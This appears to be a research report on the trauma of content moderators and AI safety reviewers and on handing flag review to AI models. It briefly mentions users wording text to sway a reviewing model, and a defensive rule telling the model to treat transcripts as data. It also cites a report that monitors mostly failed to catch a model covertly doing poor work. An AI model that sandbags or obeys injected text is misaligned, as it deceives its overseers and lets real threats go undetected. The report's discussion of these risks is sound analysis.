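The better-known diagnoses from Kenya are of Facebook moderators. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a psychiatrist, assessing moderators for a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 of them. The diagnoses may well be right, but claimants have a reason to stress their symptoms, and there was no comparison group. We also can't tell from these diagnoses what share of all Sama's moderators became ill.

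There are two main lawsuits. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging exploitation and damage to his and his colleagues' mental health. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that about 185 others sued in 2023 over the loss of their jobs and are seeking $1.6 billion, and that Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices. Mediation failed. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it but lost on appeal in September 2024.

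As far as public reports show, no court has yet ruled in these cases on whether the companies are liable. The labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026. In April it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, described the dispute as unresolved in mid-November, when a human rights group called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

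### Facebook's $52 million settlement

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had given them PTSD and other conditions. It admitted no wrongdoing. The Verge reported that the settlement covered 11,250 people, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each moderator would get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more.

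Facebook also promised easier access to counselling and new tools that, by default, muted videos and showed them in black and white. The settlement made these measures a model for the industry before there was good evidence that they worked. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the job had caused the moderators' illnesses. A Spanish court has since ruled that a moderator's mental illness was work-related, according to Spence and DeMarco.

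### How reading conversations differs

Reading about a murder is probably less shocking than watching one, so safety reviewers may have fewer of the flashbacks that moderators describe. Text could still cause them, though, because readers form their own images. In the international sample, moderators who tended to think in vivid images had somewhat more PTSD symptoms, although the US study did not confirm this. Some reviewers also see graphic images, such as those who check uploads for child sexual abuse.

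Conversations can also be harder to review than posts because a reviewer may spend longer on each one. Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision. A safety reviewer may spend 15 minutes reading a teenager's account of her stepfather's abuse, including what she has tried and why nobody believed her. This makes it easier to care about her, which may harm the reviewer. In the US study, people with more empathy had more symptoms of depression, but this was not true of the international sample.

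The user may also still be in danger when a reviewer reads the conversation. In this respect, reviewers are more like emergency dispatchers than moderators, and Gauthier and colleagues cite research linking this kind of indirect exposure to PTSD and depression. Unlike a dispatcher, who can talk to the caller and send an ambulance, a safety reviewer usually can't contact the user and may never learn what happened after closing the case.

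Red-teamers, who test AI models by provoking them into harmful answers, also read disturbing AI conversations. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their work with content moderation and draws on evidence about moderators' distress. Red-teamers write the user's half of the conversation themselves, so they at least know no real user is about to be hurt.

### The burden of deciding on a referral

The best experiments on whether making decisions adds to the harm found that it did not. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation (2026)* compared people who judged disturbing images with people who only looked at them. In one experiment, those who only looked felt worse, perhaps because having a task distances people from the images. These findings may not apply to reviewers who must decide whether to send the police to someone's home, since the participants made no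 such decisions.

Safety reviewers can later read in the news about the consequences of their mistakes. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is an example, but no one has published a study of how the OpenAI employees who had discussed the case fared. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own values. It seems a real danger for people who recommended a referral and were overruled, and for those who dismissed a case themselves.

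Such mistakes would be common in the earlier ChatGPT example, where reviewers dismiss about 16 people a week who are planning violence, or roughly one a year for each reviewer. Most of those people may never attack anyone, but a reviewer can't know that. A reviewer who wrongly refers someone may also feel guilty, particularly if the police hurt them.

Requiring two people to make the most serious decisions should spread this burden as well as prevent abuse. After an attack, the company should tell the reviewers involved before they see it in the news, and keep any investigation separate from their counselling. These precautions are sensible, but nobody appears to have tested them on safety reviewers.

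### Blurring, greyscale and softened text

Blurring pictures or removing their colour is one of the most popular protections, but the newest evidence is discouraging. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to judge normal, blurred or grey versions of the same 32 images, most of them disturbing. The three groups had similar changes in mood and anxiety, and similar numbers of intrusive memories of the images in the next few minutes.

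In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Those who chose blur or greyscale became about as anxious as the others (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.25). They believed their choice had helped, but they rated their intrusive memories as more distressing than the others did (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations), perhaps because more sensitive people were more likely to choose those formats. Only about 6% of participants across the two experiments said they had worked as moderators, and participants could not adjust the blur.

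Earlier trials, which Lewitzka and colleagues review, had mixed results. In one, 76 real moderators had more positive feelings after two weeks with greyscale images, while 37 others had fewer after two weeks with blurred images. Neither change reduced negative feelings. All the moderators had seen normal images first, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. In another trial, people who could adjust the blur with a slider had more positive feelings afterwards than people who saw unblurred images.

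Greyscale is cheap and did not noticeably reduce accuracy in the new experiments, so companies might as well offer it to reviewers who see images. They should not count it as protection against trauma.

Changing text is more relevant to conversations. *HateBuffer (2025)* describes a tool that rewrites hateful comments in milder words, hides whom they target and lets moderators reveal the original. In a simulated task with 80 people, those who used the tool rated the comments as less severe, but they felt no better and no less tired than those who read the originals. The paper also describes an experiment in which cute and relaxing pictures during breaks did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

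Softening the text would also be risky in safety review, because the exact wording of a threat can matter. A brief warning such as "describes child abuse" would keep the wording intact and let the reviewer prepare. Moderators in Africa asked for such warnings, but that doesn't show whether the warnings reduce distress.

### Limits on exposure, rotation and choice

The evidence for limiting exposure is better, though it comes only from surveys. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored hardly any lower than the weekly or monthly group. In the African survey, more frequent exposure also went with more distress after adjusting for factors such as time in the job.

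Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and hours of distressing content per day. But most of their participants spent about four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because employers capped the hours, so the study provides little evidence about people who view it for eight. None of these surveys can rule out that distressed people are simply more likely to describe content as distressing.

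A four-hour daily cap seems reasonable until there is better evidence. In the ChatGPT example, it would cut each reviewer's reading time from 30 to 20 hours a week and raise the number of reviewers needed from 750 to 1,125. Reviewers could spend the remaining hours on milder work, such as spam or stolen accounts.

Spence and DeMarco also recommend rotating people between types of content. This may help, but it makes it harder for reviewers to become experts in suicide or extremism. Their results hint that it may be better to keep some days free of disturbing material than to give everyone a little every day. A company could test this by randomly assigning some teams to two hours of disturbing material every day and others to four hours every second day, then comparing their distress after three months.

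Reviewers should also be able to opt out of a whole category of content without explaining why or losing pay. For example, someone might want to avoid suicide cases after a death in the family. Letting reviewers hand back individual cases, however, would weaken the safeguard of random assignment.

### Counselling and peer support

Counselling at work has shown only modest benefits. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer trauma symptoms than those who did not, but their general distress was no lower. This comparison could understate the benefit if the moderators who most needed help were the most likely to seek it. About 61% of all participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health.

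Trust in confidentiality seems to matter a lot. About 31% of the moderators at that company had at least some concerns about confidentiality, and they were considerably more distressed than the rest. All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed in Africa described company wellness programmes as unhelpful. Several said that managers found out what moderators had told counsellors. One calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day on a shift of more than 200.

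TaskUs offers its moderators regular paid sessions on coping with stress. In a study conducted entirely by TaskUs employees, moderators' trauma symptoms did not change significantly over about a year, while burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0 on a scale of 10 to 50. The company presents the stable symptoms as encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and only 131 of the 311 participants had data for the last survey. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically, so these moderators might have done equally well without the sessions.

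Nobody seems to have run a good trial of peer support for moderators. In the international sample, moderators who felt more connected to other people had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression, but depression can also make people withdraw. Regular meetings in which reviewers discuss hard cases are cheap and could also improve their decisions.

*A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma* reports the most impressive trial result, from a randomised trial of 144 healthcare workers who had worked through the COVID-19 pandemic and kept having unwanted memories of it. The treatment group did a visual task designed to compete with the remembered images. In related trials, participants briefly recalled the memory and then played Tetris while mentally rotating the blocks. Five weeks later, the treatment group in the healthcare trial had a median of one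 intrusive memory, compared with five in the control group.

This could suit moderators, because those in the international sample reported an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks. However, it addresses only one symptom and may be less useful for a reviewer who mainly feels guilty about a decision. It is worth a trial with moderators and safety reviewers.

For now, a company should pay for outside counsellors who have experience with trauma and do not report to its managers. It should also give reviewers time for appointments during the shift, since people under pressure to clear a queue will otherwise skip them.

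### Pay, job security and freedom to talk

Among other benefits, better pay can let moderators see a private therapist, which some African moderators said they could not afford. But it may not prevent trauma symptoms. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 58% of the US moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international ones earned $30,000 or less, yet about 26% of each group scored above the cut-off for PTSD. This is weak evidence because the US group was tiny.

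Job security may matter more. In the African survey, former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower on the CORE-10 than those who had not. Having a job probably helps, although severe distress also makes it harder to find one. Moderators who had moved abroad for the job also worried about expired work permits. Outsourced jobs can disappear quickly. In April 2026, Sama announced plans to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after a contract with Meta ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

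Reviewers who lose their jobs may also lose their counselling. One former moderator who had returned to South Africa had only a Kenyan phone number to call for help, and she could not afford the calls. Because symptoms can last, companies should keep paying for treatment for at least a year after reviewers leave, including reviewers who worked for a contractor.

Confidentiality agreements can make the psychological harm worse. African moderators said theirs stopped them from discussing the work with family and friends. In the international sample, those who had told more people about their job had slightly fewer symptoms, though the US study did not find this.

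Safety reviewers need to protect users' privacy, so their confidentiality agreements can forbid them to identify users or share transcripts. But the agreements should explicitly allow them to tell relatives, doctors, lawyers and unions things like, "I read a conversation with a man who wanted to hurt his children, and I can't stop thinking about it."

### How distress may affect the work

The best-supported effect of strain is that some people quit. *HateBuffer* cites research on this, though much of the research on quitting concerns volunteers. If half of the 900 reviewers in the ChatGPT example left each year, the company would have to train 450 replacements. Beginners would make more of the decisions, and another 450 people would gain access to private conversations each year.

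There is less evidence that distress leads to wrong decisions. Several moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they had become numb, and one said that a road crash had begun to seem "just funny, it's not real". A numb safety reviewer might dismiss a real threat. Other moderators became afraid of strangers or overprotective of their children, which could make a reviewer see danger in harmless conversations.

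Distress may also make reviewers rush, since someone who dreads a queue may skim the worst passages. But tight targets and fatigue make people rush too, so speed isn't necessarily a sign of distress. Grievance could make reviewers more willing to leak conversations or accept a bribe, though none of the insider cases described earlier shows that distress was the cause.

AI companies could measure these links with the test cases they use to check accuracy. An outside researcher could compare reviewers' misses and false positives with their answers to confidential mental health questionnaires, and give the company only group results. If managers could see individual answers, reviewers would have good reason to hide their distress.

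## Handing part of the review to AI models

AI models could spare reviewers much of this distress, because nobody has to read the conversations a model handles alone. They could also cut costs and protect users' privacy. But models miss real threats too, and a company with few reviewers left may not notice when they do.

### Four ways to divide the work

A model can rank the queue, summarise conversations for a reviewer, decide clear cases alone, or give a second opinion on a reviewer's decision. Ranking gives the model the least power, since a person still makes every decision, but a low rank has the same effect as dismissing the flag if reviewers never reach the bottom of the queue.

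Summaries save reading time. In the ChatGPT example, where 750 reviewers read 90,000 flags a week, summaries that cut the time per case from 15 minutes to 5 would reduce the team to 250. But a summary of forty pages about a divorce could leave out one question about ammunition, so each statement in the summary should link to the passage it is based on. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes another use, in which a model points the reviewer to the policy clauses that matter for the case.

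Letting the model decide clear cases saves the most work. Suppose it dismisses 80% of the harmless flags and, by mistake, 2% of the real threats. About 18,000 flags remain, enough work for 150 reviewers. If the reviewers catch 80% of the real threats they see, about 64 reach investigators each week, compared with 65 without the model. If the model wrongly dismisses 20% of the real threats, only 52 reach them. A company needs to know which error rate is closer to the truth before it relies on the model, and finding out could take a long time because the flags include only 81 real threats a week.

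One way to pick out the clear cases is to use the model's own confidence, as Microsoft does for Azure. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of AI moderators, sending people the half of cases where the model was least confident lowered the error rate among the rest, though the size of the drop varied between models.

The model can give a second opinion by reading a case after the reviewer has decided. A second reviewer then looks at any disagreement. Reviewers in the example dismiss 16 real threats a week. Suppose the model's decision differs from the reviewer's on half of those dismissals, and also on 2% of the 89,100 correct ones. The company then needs about 15 more reviewers to read the disputed cases. If they correctly identify 80% of the real threats in those cases, the company finds about six more threats a week. By comparison, lowering the detection threshold took 3,000 more reviewers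 to find three or four more threats a week.

Meta began using language models for second opinions on some content in January 2025, according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) tested five ways to combine models with human judgement, including filtering out clearly harmless material and spotting reviewers' likely mistakes.

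Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports that running a large model on everything users write is impractical for a big platform. Cheaper classifiers therefore still have to do the first pass, but running a large model on the conversations they flag is affordable. At an invented price of 10 cents a conversation, 90,000 flags would cost $9,000 a week, while 22,500 hours of human reading at $20 an hour would cost $450,000.

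### How a model applies a written policy

A general-purpose language model can do this work without special training. The company gives it the policy and a transcript, roughly as follows.

1. The company writes the instructions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, divided the policy of the social network Bluesky into short definitions of each violation (242 words), the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words) and detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words).
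2. Software adds the transcript, marks who wrote each message, and tells the model to treat the text as material to judge and not as instructions.
3. The model answers narrow questions. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol. For a threat, the questions might be whether the target is a real person, whether the user has a weapon and whether the text is fiction.
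4. The model quotes the passages and rules behind each answer, so that a reviewer can check them.
5. Software combines the answers by fixed rules and dismisses the case, puts it in a reviewer's queue or escalates it.

For the user who wrote that his manager locks up alone on Fridays and will get "what's coming to her", the model might record that the target is real, that he knows when she is alone, that he mentions no weapon and that his intent is unclear. If the company requires a person to read every case with a real target and unclear intent, this one goes to a reviewer even if the model rates him as probably just angry.

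Detailed instructions help a lot. When Majumdar and colleagues added the detailed rules, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

The models seemed to use only part of the policy. When asked for supporting rules, one model never cited about half of the 177. Two models often disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, with one citing the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. A company could fix some of these disagreements by stating which rule takes priority. The citations make a verdict easier to check, but they don't prove that the cited rule led to it.

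A company can also show the model past decisions instead of rules. For the best model, this worked about as well (an F1 of 0.59, against 0.60 with rules) but took about three times as much time and money.

Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, found that some models ran past the length limit and that the providers' own safety filters blocked some posts. In safety review, a person should read these cases, because the filters are likely to block some of the worst material.

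### Models compared with human moderators

Levi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI models with professional reviewers. They work for Zefr, which checks whether videos are suitable to advertise next to. On 1,500 videos, the reviewers had an F1 of 0.98 and cost $974, or 65 cents a video. The best models scored 0.91 and cost $28 to $56. GPT-4o missed 36% of the videos about death, injury or military conflict, and every model mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for one about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

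| Study | Cases | Who set the right answers | Main result | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | 1,500 videos | Professional reviewers, with a senior colleague checking a sample | F1 of 0.98 for people, 0.91 for the best models | Death, injury and conflict; languages other than English |
| Chou and colleagues | English text posts on Bluesky | Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers | On rudeness, models matched Bluesky's decisions 84% to 91% of the time; people agreed with each other 83% to 92% of the time | Threats and intolerance |
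| Majumdar and colleagues | 4,000 Bluesky posts | Two of the researchers, with a third settling disagreements | On random posts, F1 of 0.60 for the best model, 0.22 for Bluesky's own system | Many false positives among random posts |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | 540,000 tweets | Three trained native speakers per tweet | No model could reliably decide alone | Non-European languages; offensive tweets that were not hateful |

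In the study by Chou and colleagues, models disagreed with Bluesky's moderators about rudeness roughly as often as people disagreed with each other. The models caught a smaller share of the threats and intolerant posts, which is worrying for safety review. (The paper's abstract has this the other way round, but the figures support it.)

Majumdar and colleagues' result favors the models, but it doesn't show that they are better than people. Bluesky's system combines software and moderators, and the moderators probably never saw most of the posts it missed. The random sample also had only about 27 violations, so the best model's recall of 67% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 81%. Running that model, Gemini 3.5, on all 4,000 posts cost about one cent a post.

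That model wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless random posts. In the ChatGPT example, a model with the same error rate would flag more than 13 million harmless users a week, although detecting planned violence is a different task from detecting rude or sexual posts.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports that GPT-5.1 caught a large share of hateful tweets only by labelling many harmless ones as hateful too. Older classifiers often mistook swearing for hate, and sometimes flagged people who were only quoting hate speech.

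None of these studies tested models on long private conversations with people who might be planning violence. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) suggests that such conversations would be hard for models. It found that models overreacted to surface features of a text, and that agreement on the right label was lower when the label depended on what the author meant or endorsed, which is usually the main question in safety review.

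### When human decisions are the answer key

Most of these comparisons treat human decisions as correct, which makes it hard for a model to look better than the people it might replace. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect model would score 90%, while a model that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

The 0.98 for Zefr's reviewers partly measures how much people at the same company agree, because a senior colleague checked a sample of their work. In one case, all the models correctly put a video about a fictional serial killer in the death and injury category, but the first reviewer did not. If the senior colleague had not corrected the first reviewer, the models' answers would have counted as wrong.

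A model trained on reviewers' past decisions can learn their mistakes. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' appeal decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Appeal decisions are probably better training data than first decisions because the cases have been reviewed twice, but they include few wrongly dismissed cases.

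In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would use AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that AI misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, the published figures will understate how much remains. Human measurement has problems too. Meta's estimate of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

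A fairer test would give experts the cases where the model and the reviewer disagreed, without telling them who had decided what. The experts should also judge a sample of the cases where both agreed, because shared mistakes would otherwise stay hidden. Police findings after a referral are a useful extra check that doesn't depend on anyone's labels, although there are few referrals to learn from.

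### The case for fewer human readers

Privacy is one of the best reasons to use models. If a model dismissed 80% of the harmless flags in the ChatGPT example, people would read about 72,000 fewer private conversations a week. The company would also need 600 fewer reviewers, which would leave criminals fewer people to bribe. Engineers could still access the stored conversations, and sending them to another company's model would create a new risk. Chou and colleagues found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card roughly matched the accuracy of much larger commercial models, so a company could keep the conversations on its own machines.

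Models can also review some of the material that distresses reviewers. Meta (2026) plans to have AI systems do repetitive reviews of graphic content. This should reduce how often people see it, but the cases left for them may be the hardest and most upsetting. A company that automates the easy cases should therefore not expect the remaining reviewers to get through as many cases as before.

A model can apply the same rules at the end of a night shift as at the start. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when its instructions were more detailed. Different models agree with each other less often, so replacing one can suddenly change which users get flagged. Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Before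 such a switch, a company should run both models on the same test cases.

Language coverage is another advantage. Meta claims that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages. A model could at least give a first reading of a Maltese conversation when no Maltese-speaking reviewer is available. But a model can produce an answer in a language without being accurate in it, and Meta has not published error rates for each language.

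Models can sometimes detect patterns that people miss. Meta describes an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI identified the combination as a threat. The same ability could help flag a user who asks about a courthouse over several evenings without writing an alarming message.

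### Clio and what followed it

Anthropic showed in 2024 that a company can learn a lot about how people use a chatbot without staff reading individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues described the system in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the groups, such as "help with job applications".

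The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. They also used it to study a million conversations with Claude.

Clio was useful for safety as well as research. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked fairly harmless. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged some people who wanted help with their CVs and some who were discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

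Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), using models to classify more than a million conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them. Google researchers went further in *Urania* (2025) by using differential privacy, which adds random noise to put a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result.

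Anthropic has also adapted the idea to monitoring. When Claude operates a computer for a user, a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal misuse spread over many small steps. People can then examine the suspicious cases.

These systems can't replace safety review. One person's conversations about planning an attack won't form a large group, and Clio hides small groups to protect privacy. It is much better suited to finding common false positives, new kinds of misuse and coordinated accounts.

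### The case against

A model can repeat one mistake across the entire queue. If it doesn't know a slang word for a gun, it could misjudge every case that uses the word among 90,000, whereas a reviewer with the same gap may misjudge a few of the 120 cases they read each week. A software fault can affect just as many cases. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, but did not say whether an AI model was involved. A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes, but the models in Majumdar and colleagues' study usually gave the same answers.

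The user writes much of the text that the reviewing model judges, and may word it to influence the verdict. Companies should test for this before relying on a model, and people should keep reading a random sample of the cases it dismisses. Monitoring other AI models is difficult too. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors had mostly failed to catch a model covertly doing poor work.

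Accountability is weaker when no person made the decision. A court can ask a reviewer what they saw and why they dismissed it, but it can't usefully question a model. If a model alone had dismissed the Tumbler Ridge conversations, there would have been no staff debate for the victims' families to discover. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) argues that accuracy is too narrow a goal for moderation, and that models should also explain decisions and help users take part in the process. For example, a model might show a banned user the rule and the passage that led to the ban.

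Keeping a person in the process doesn't help much if that person approves whatever the model recommends. People often rely too heavily on machine labels, and Help Net Security reports research in which moderators were more likely to accept incorrect explanations because the model wrote fluently. A company could occasionally give reviewers a summary with a deliberate error and count how many notice, since the human check is mainly a formality if most of them don't.

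### Automation and job cuts at Meta and TikTok

Social media platforms automated most of their moderation before they adopted large language models. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million decisions that eight large platforms reported in the EU between September 2023 and January 2024, and found that the vast majority were automated. Language models are now taking over cases that platforms used to send to people.

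Meta has gone furthest, as far as is publicly known. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Meta had replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models, and planned to raise this to about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (heise online). The Decoder's summary dates the 50% figure to 2025. Insiders said the change would save billions of dollars, but Meta denies that cost is the reason.

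The first job losses are at outside suppliers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as a company whose moderators Meta has used. Meta's own staff have been affected too. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people.

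TikTok has repeatedly cut its moderation staff. In August 2025 it announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI, and its EU moderation team shrank by 41% between October 2024 and the first half of 2026.

| When | Where | Reported cuts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Singapore, and reportedly Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe | Trust and safety jobs, number not disclosed |
| August 2026 | Nashville | Office closure and 250 layoffs, affecting moderation staff |
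| August 2026 | Dublin | About 300 fewer jobs overall, after the creation of 320 new ones |

The figures come from *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026), *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) and *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026). Some dismissed moderators are contesting the cuts, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

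The effect on errors is disputed. Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. In an earlier test, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But employees told the Guardian that the AI often misunderstands nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrongful removal reversed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because the systems could be more accurate on average but worse at unusual cases. Meta didn't explain in its statement who judged the mistakes.

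Meta's published error rate can't settle this. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and it counts those posts in the hundreds of billions. If there were 200 billion, nearly 200 million could have been wrongly removed. The share of removals that were wrong would be more informative. There seems to be no independent measurement of errors before and after the cuts at either company.

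Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can automate the handling of user complaints about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely solely on automated means. They can still automate the original decision. The rule doesn't specify how closely staff must look, so having someone approve hundreds of AI verdicts an hour might comply with its wording, though it would hardly serve the rule's purpose. Article 20 applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, with exceptions for small companies, so it may not cover a ban over a private chatbot conversation.

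### Which decisions should keep a person

A reasonable rule of thumb is to let a model decide alone when a mistake would do little harm, the company could easily undo it, and the affected person would probably notice and complain. A human reviewer should make decisions that could seriously hurt someone or would be hard to reverse. Meta's plan similarly keeps people involved in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement.

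A model can safely block spam on its own. If it wrongly blocks a batch of messages, the sender will notice and can appeal, and the company can restore them the same day. A person should still review an appeal from a small business that has lost its account.

Waiting for a human reviewer could be dangerous for a suicidal teenager, so the model should immediately respond with care and offer a crisis line. This does little harm if the teenager turns out to be writing a song. A trained person should decide whether to alert a parent, ideally within an hour, because the parent may be the reason the teenager is in distress. The company needs enough night staff to meet that deadline, since an alert the next morning may be too late.

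A suspected attack plan is the hardest case. A model can refuse to help, move the case to the top of the queue and gather the relevant messages, but a person should decide whether to call the police. Dismissing a real plan can be just as harmful, and nobody would complain about it, so the rule seems to require a person for every dismissal too. With 90,000 flags a week, that would mean keeping all 750 reviewers. As a workable compromise, the model could dismiss clearly harmless flags, such as song lyrics, while people check a sample of those dismissals. If the model finds signs of a real target or real preparation, only a person should be able to close the case.

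## Checking the review operation from outside

Outsiders can't read the conversations that reviewers judge, so they rarely know whether a dismissal, a ban or a call to the police was right. They have to rely on appeals, the figures companies publish and small tests of their own. Most available data comes from social media, because European law requires large platforms to publish how often they reverse their decisions.

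### How often platforms reverse themselves

An appeal makes a company look at the same case twice. If it often reverses its first decisions, there is probably something wrong with them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), users can complain to a platform about a removal, a suspension or a refusal to remove something they reported. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the largest platforms first had to report the results of these complaints in a common format for the second half of 2025.

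Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* added up these results and found that the platforms that disclosed outcomes had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | About 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
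| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The 39.1% is one analyst's calculation from the platforms' self-reported figures, and it leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. But it is in line with other evidence. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives an official rate of 30% of 165 million appealed decisions for the DSA's first two years. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that the company restored content after 35% of complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025.

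The differences between services are hard to interpret. YouTube's rate could be low because its first decisions are good, or because its appeal reviewers tend to uphold them regardless of merit. Many of the complaints may also be baseless, since YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months.

### Why this is not a human error rate

Most people who lose a post never complain. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary Facebook content in the EU. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 items. If everyone who stayed silent had deserved the removal, Meta was wrong about 3.3% of the time. If the silent users had been wronged as often as those who complained, it was wrong 35% of the time. The true rate is probably somewhere between these, but the appeals data can't narrow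 it down. (The figures are approximate, because some complaints concern earlier removals.)

Software also made many of the first decisions. It carried out 81% of those Facebook removals, and the share varied greatly by category.

| Reason for removal | Removals by software | Complaints that led Meta to restore the content |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
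| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| All removals | 81% | 35% |

Violence and incitement is the category closest to safety review. People made most of these removals, and Meta restored the content after only 16% of complaints. Meta doesn't disclose which complaints concerned human decisions, so we can't conclude from this that people make fewer mistakes than software. A second reviewer may also defer to the first when a threat is ambiguous, which could leave more mistakes uncorrected than in a category like nudity, where they may be obvious at second glance.

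Facebook's handling of legal notices comes closer to testing human decisions alone. These notices are reports that something is illegal, such as a defamatory post, and Meta has people review all of them. It took no action on about 527,000 notices in the first half of 2025. In the same period it received 6,296 complaints from people who had reported content on legal grounds, and it removed the content in 43% of those cases. The reviewers' overall error rate is probably lower than that, because only about 1% of the people whose notices failed seem to have complained, and they probably had better cases than the rest.

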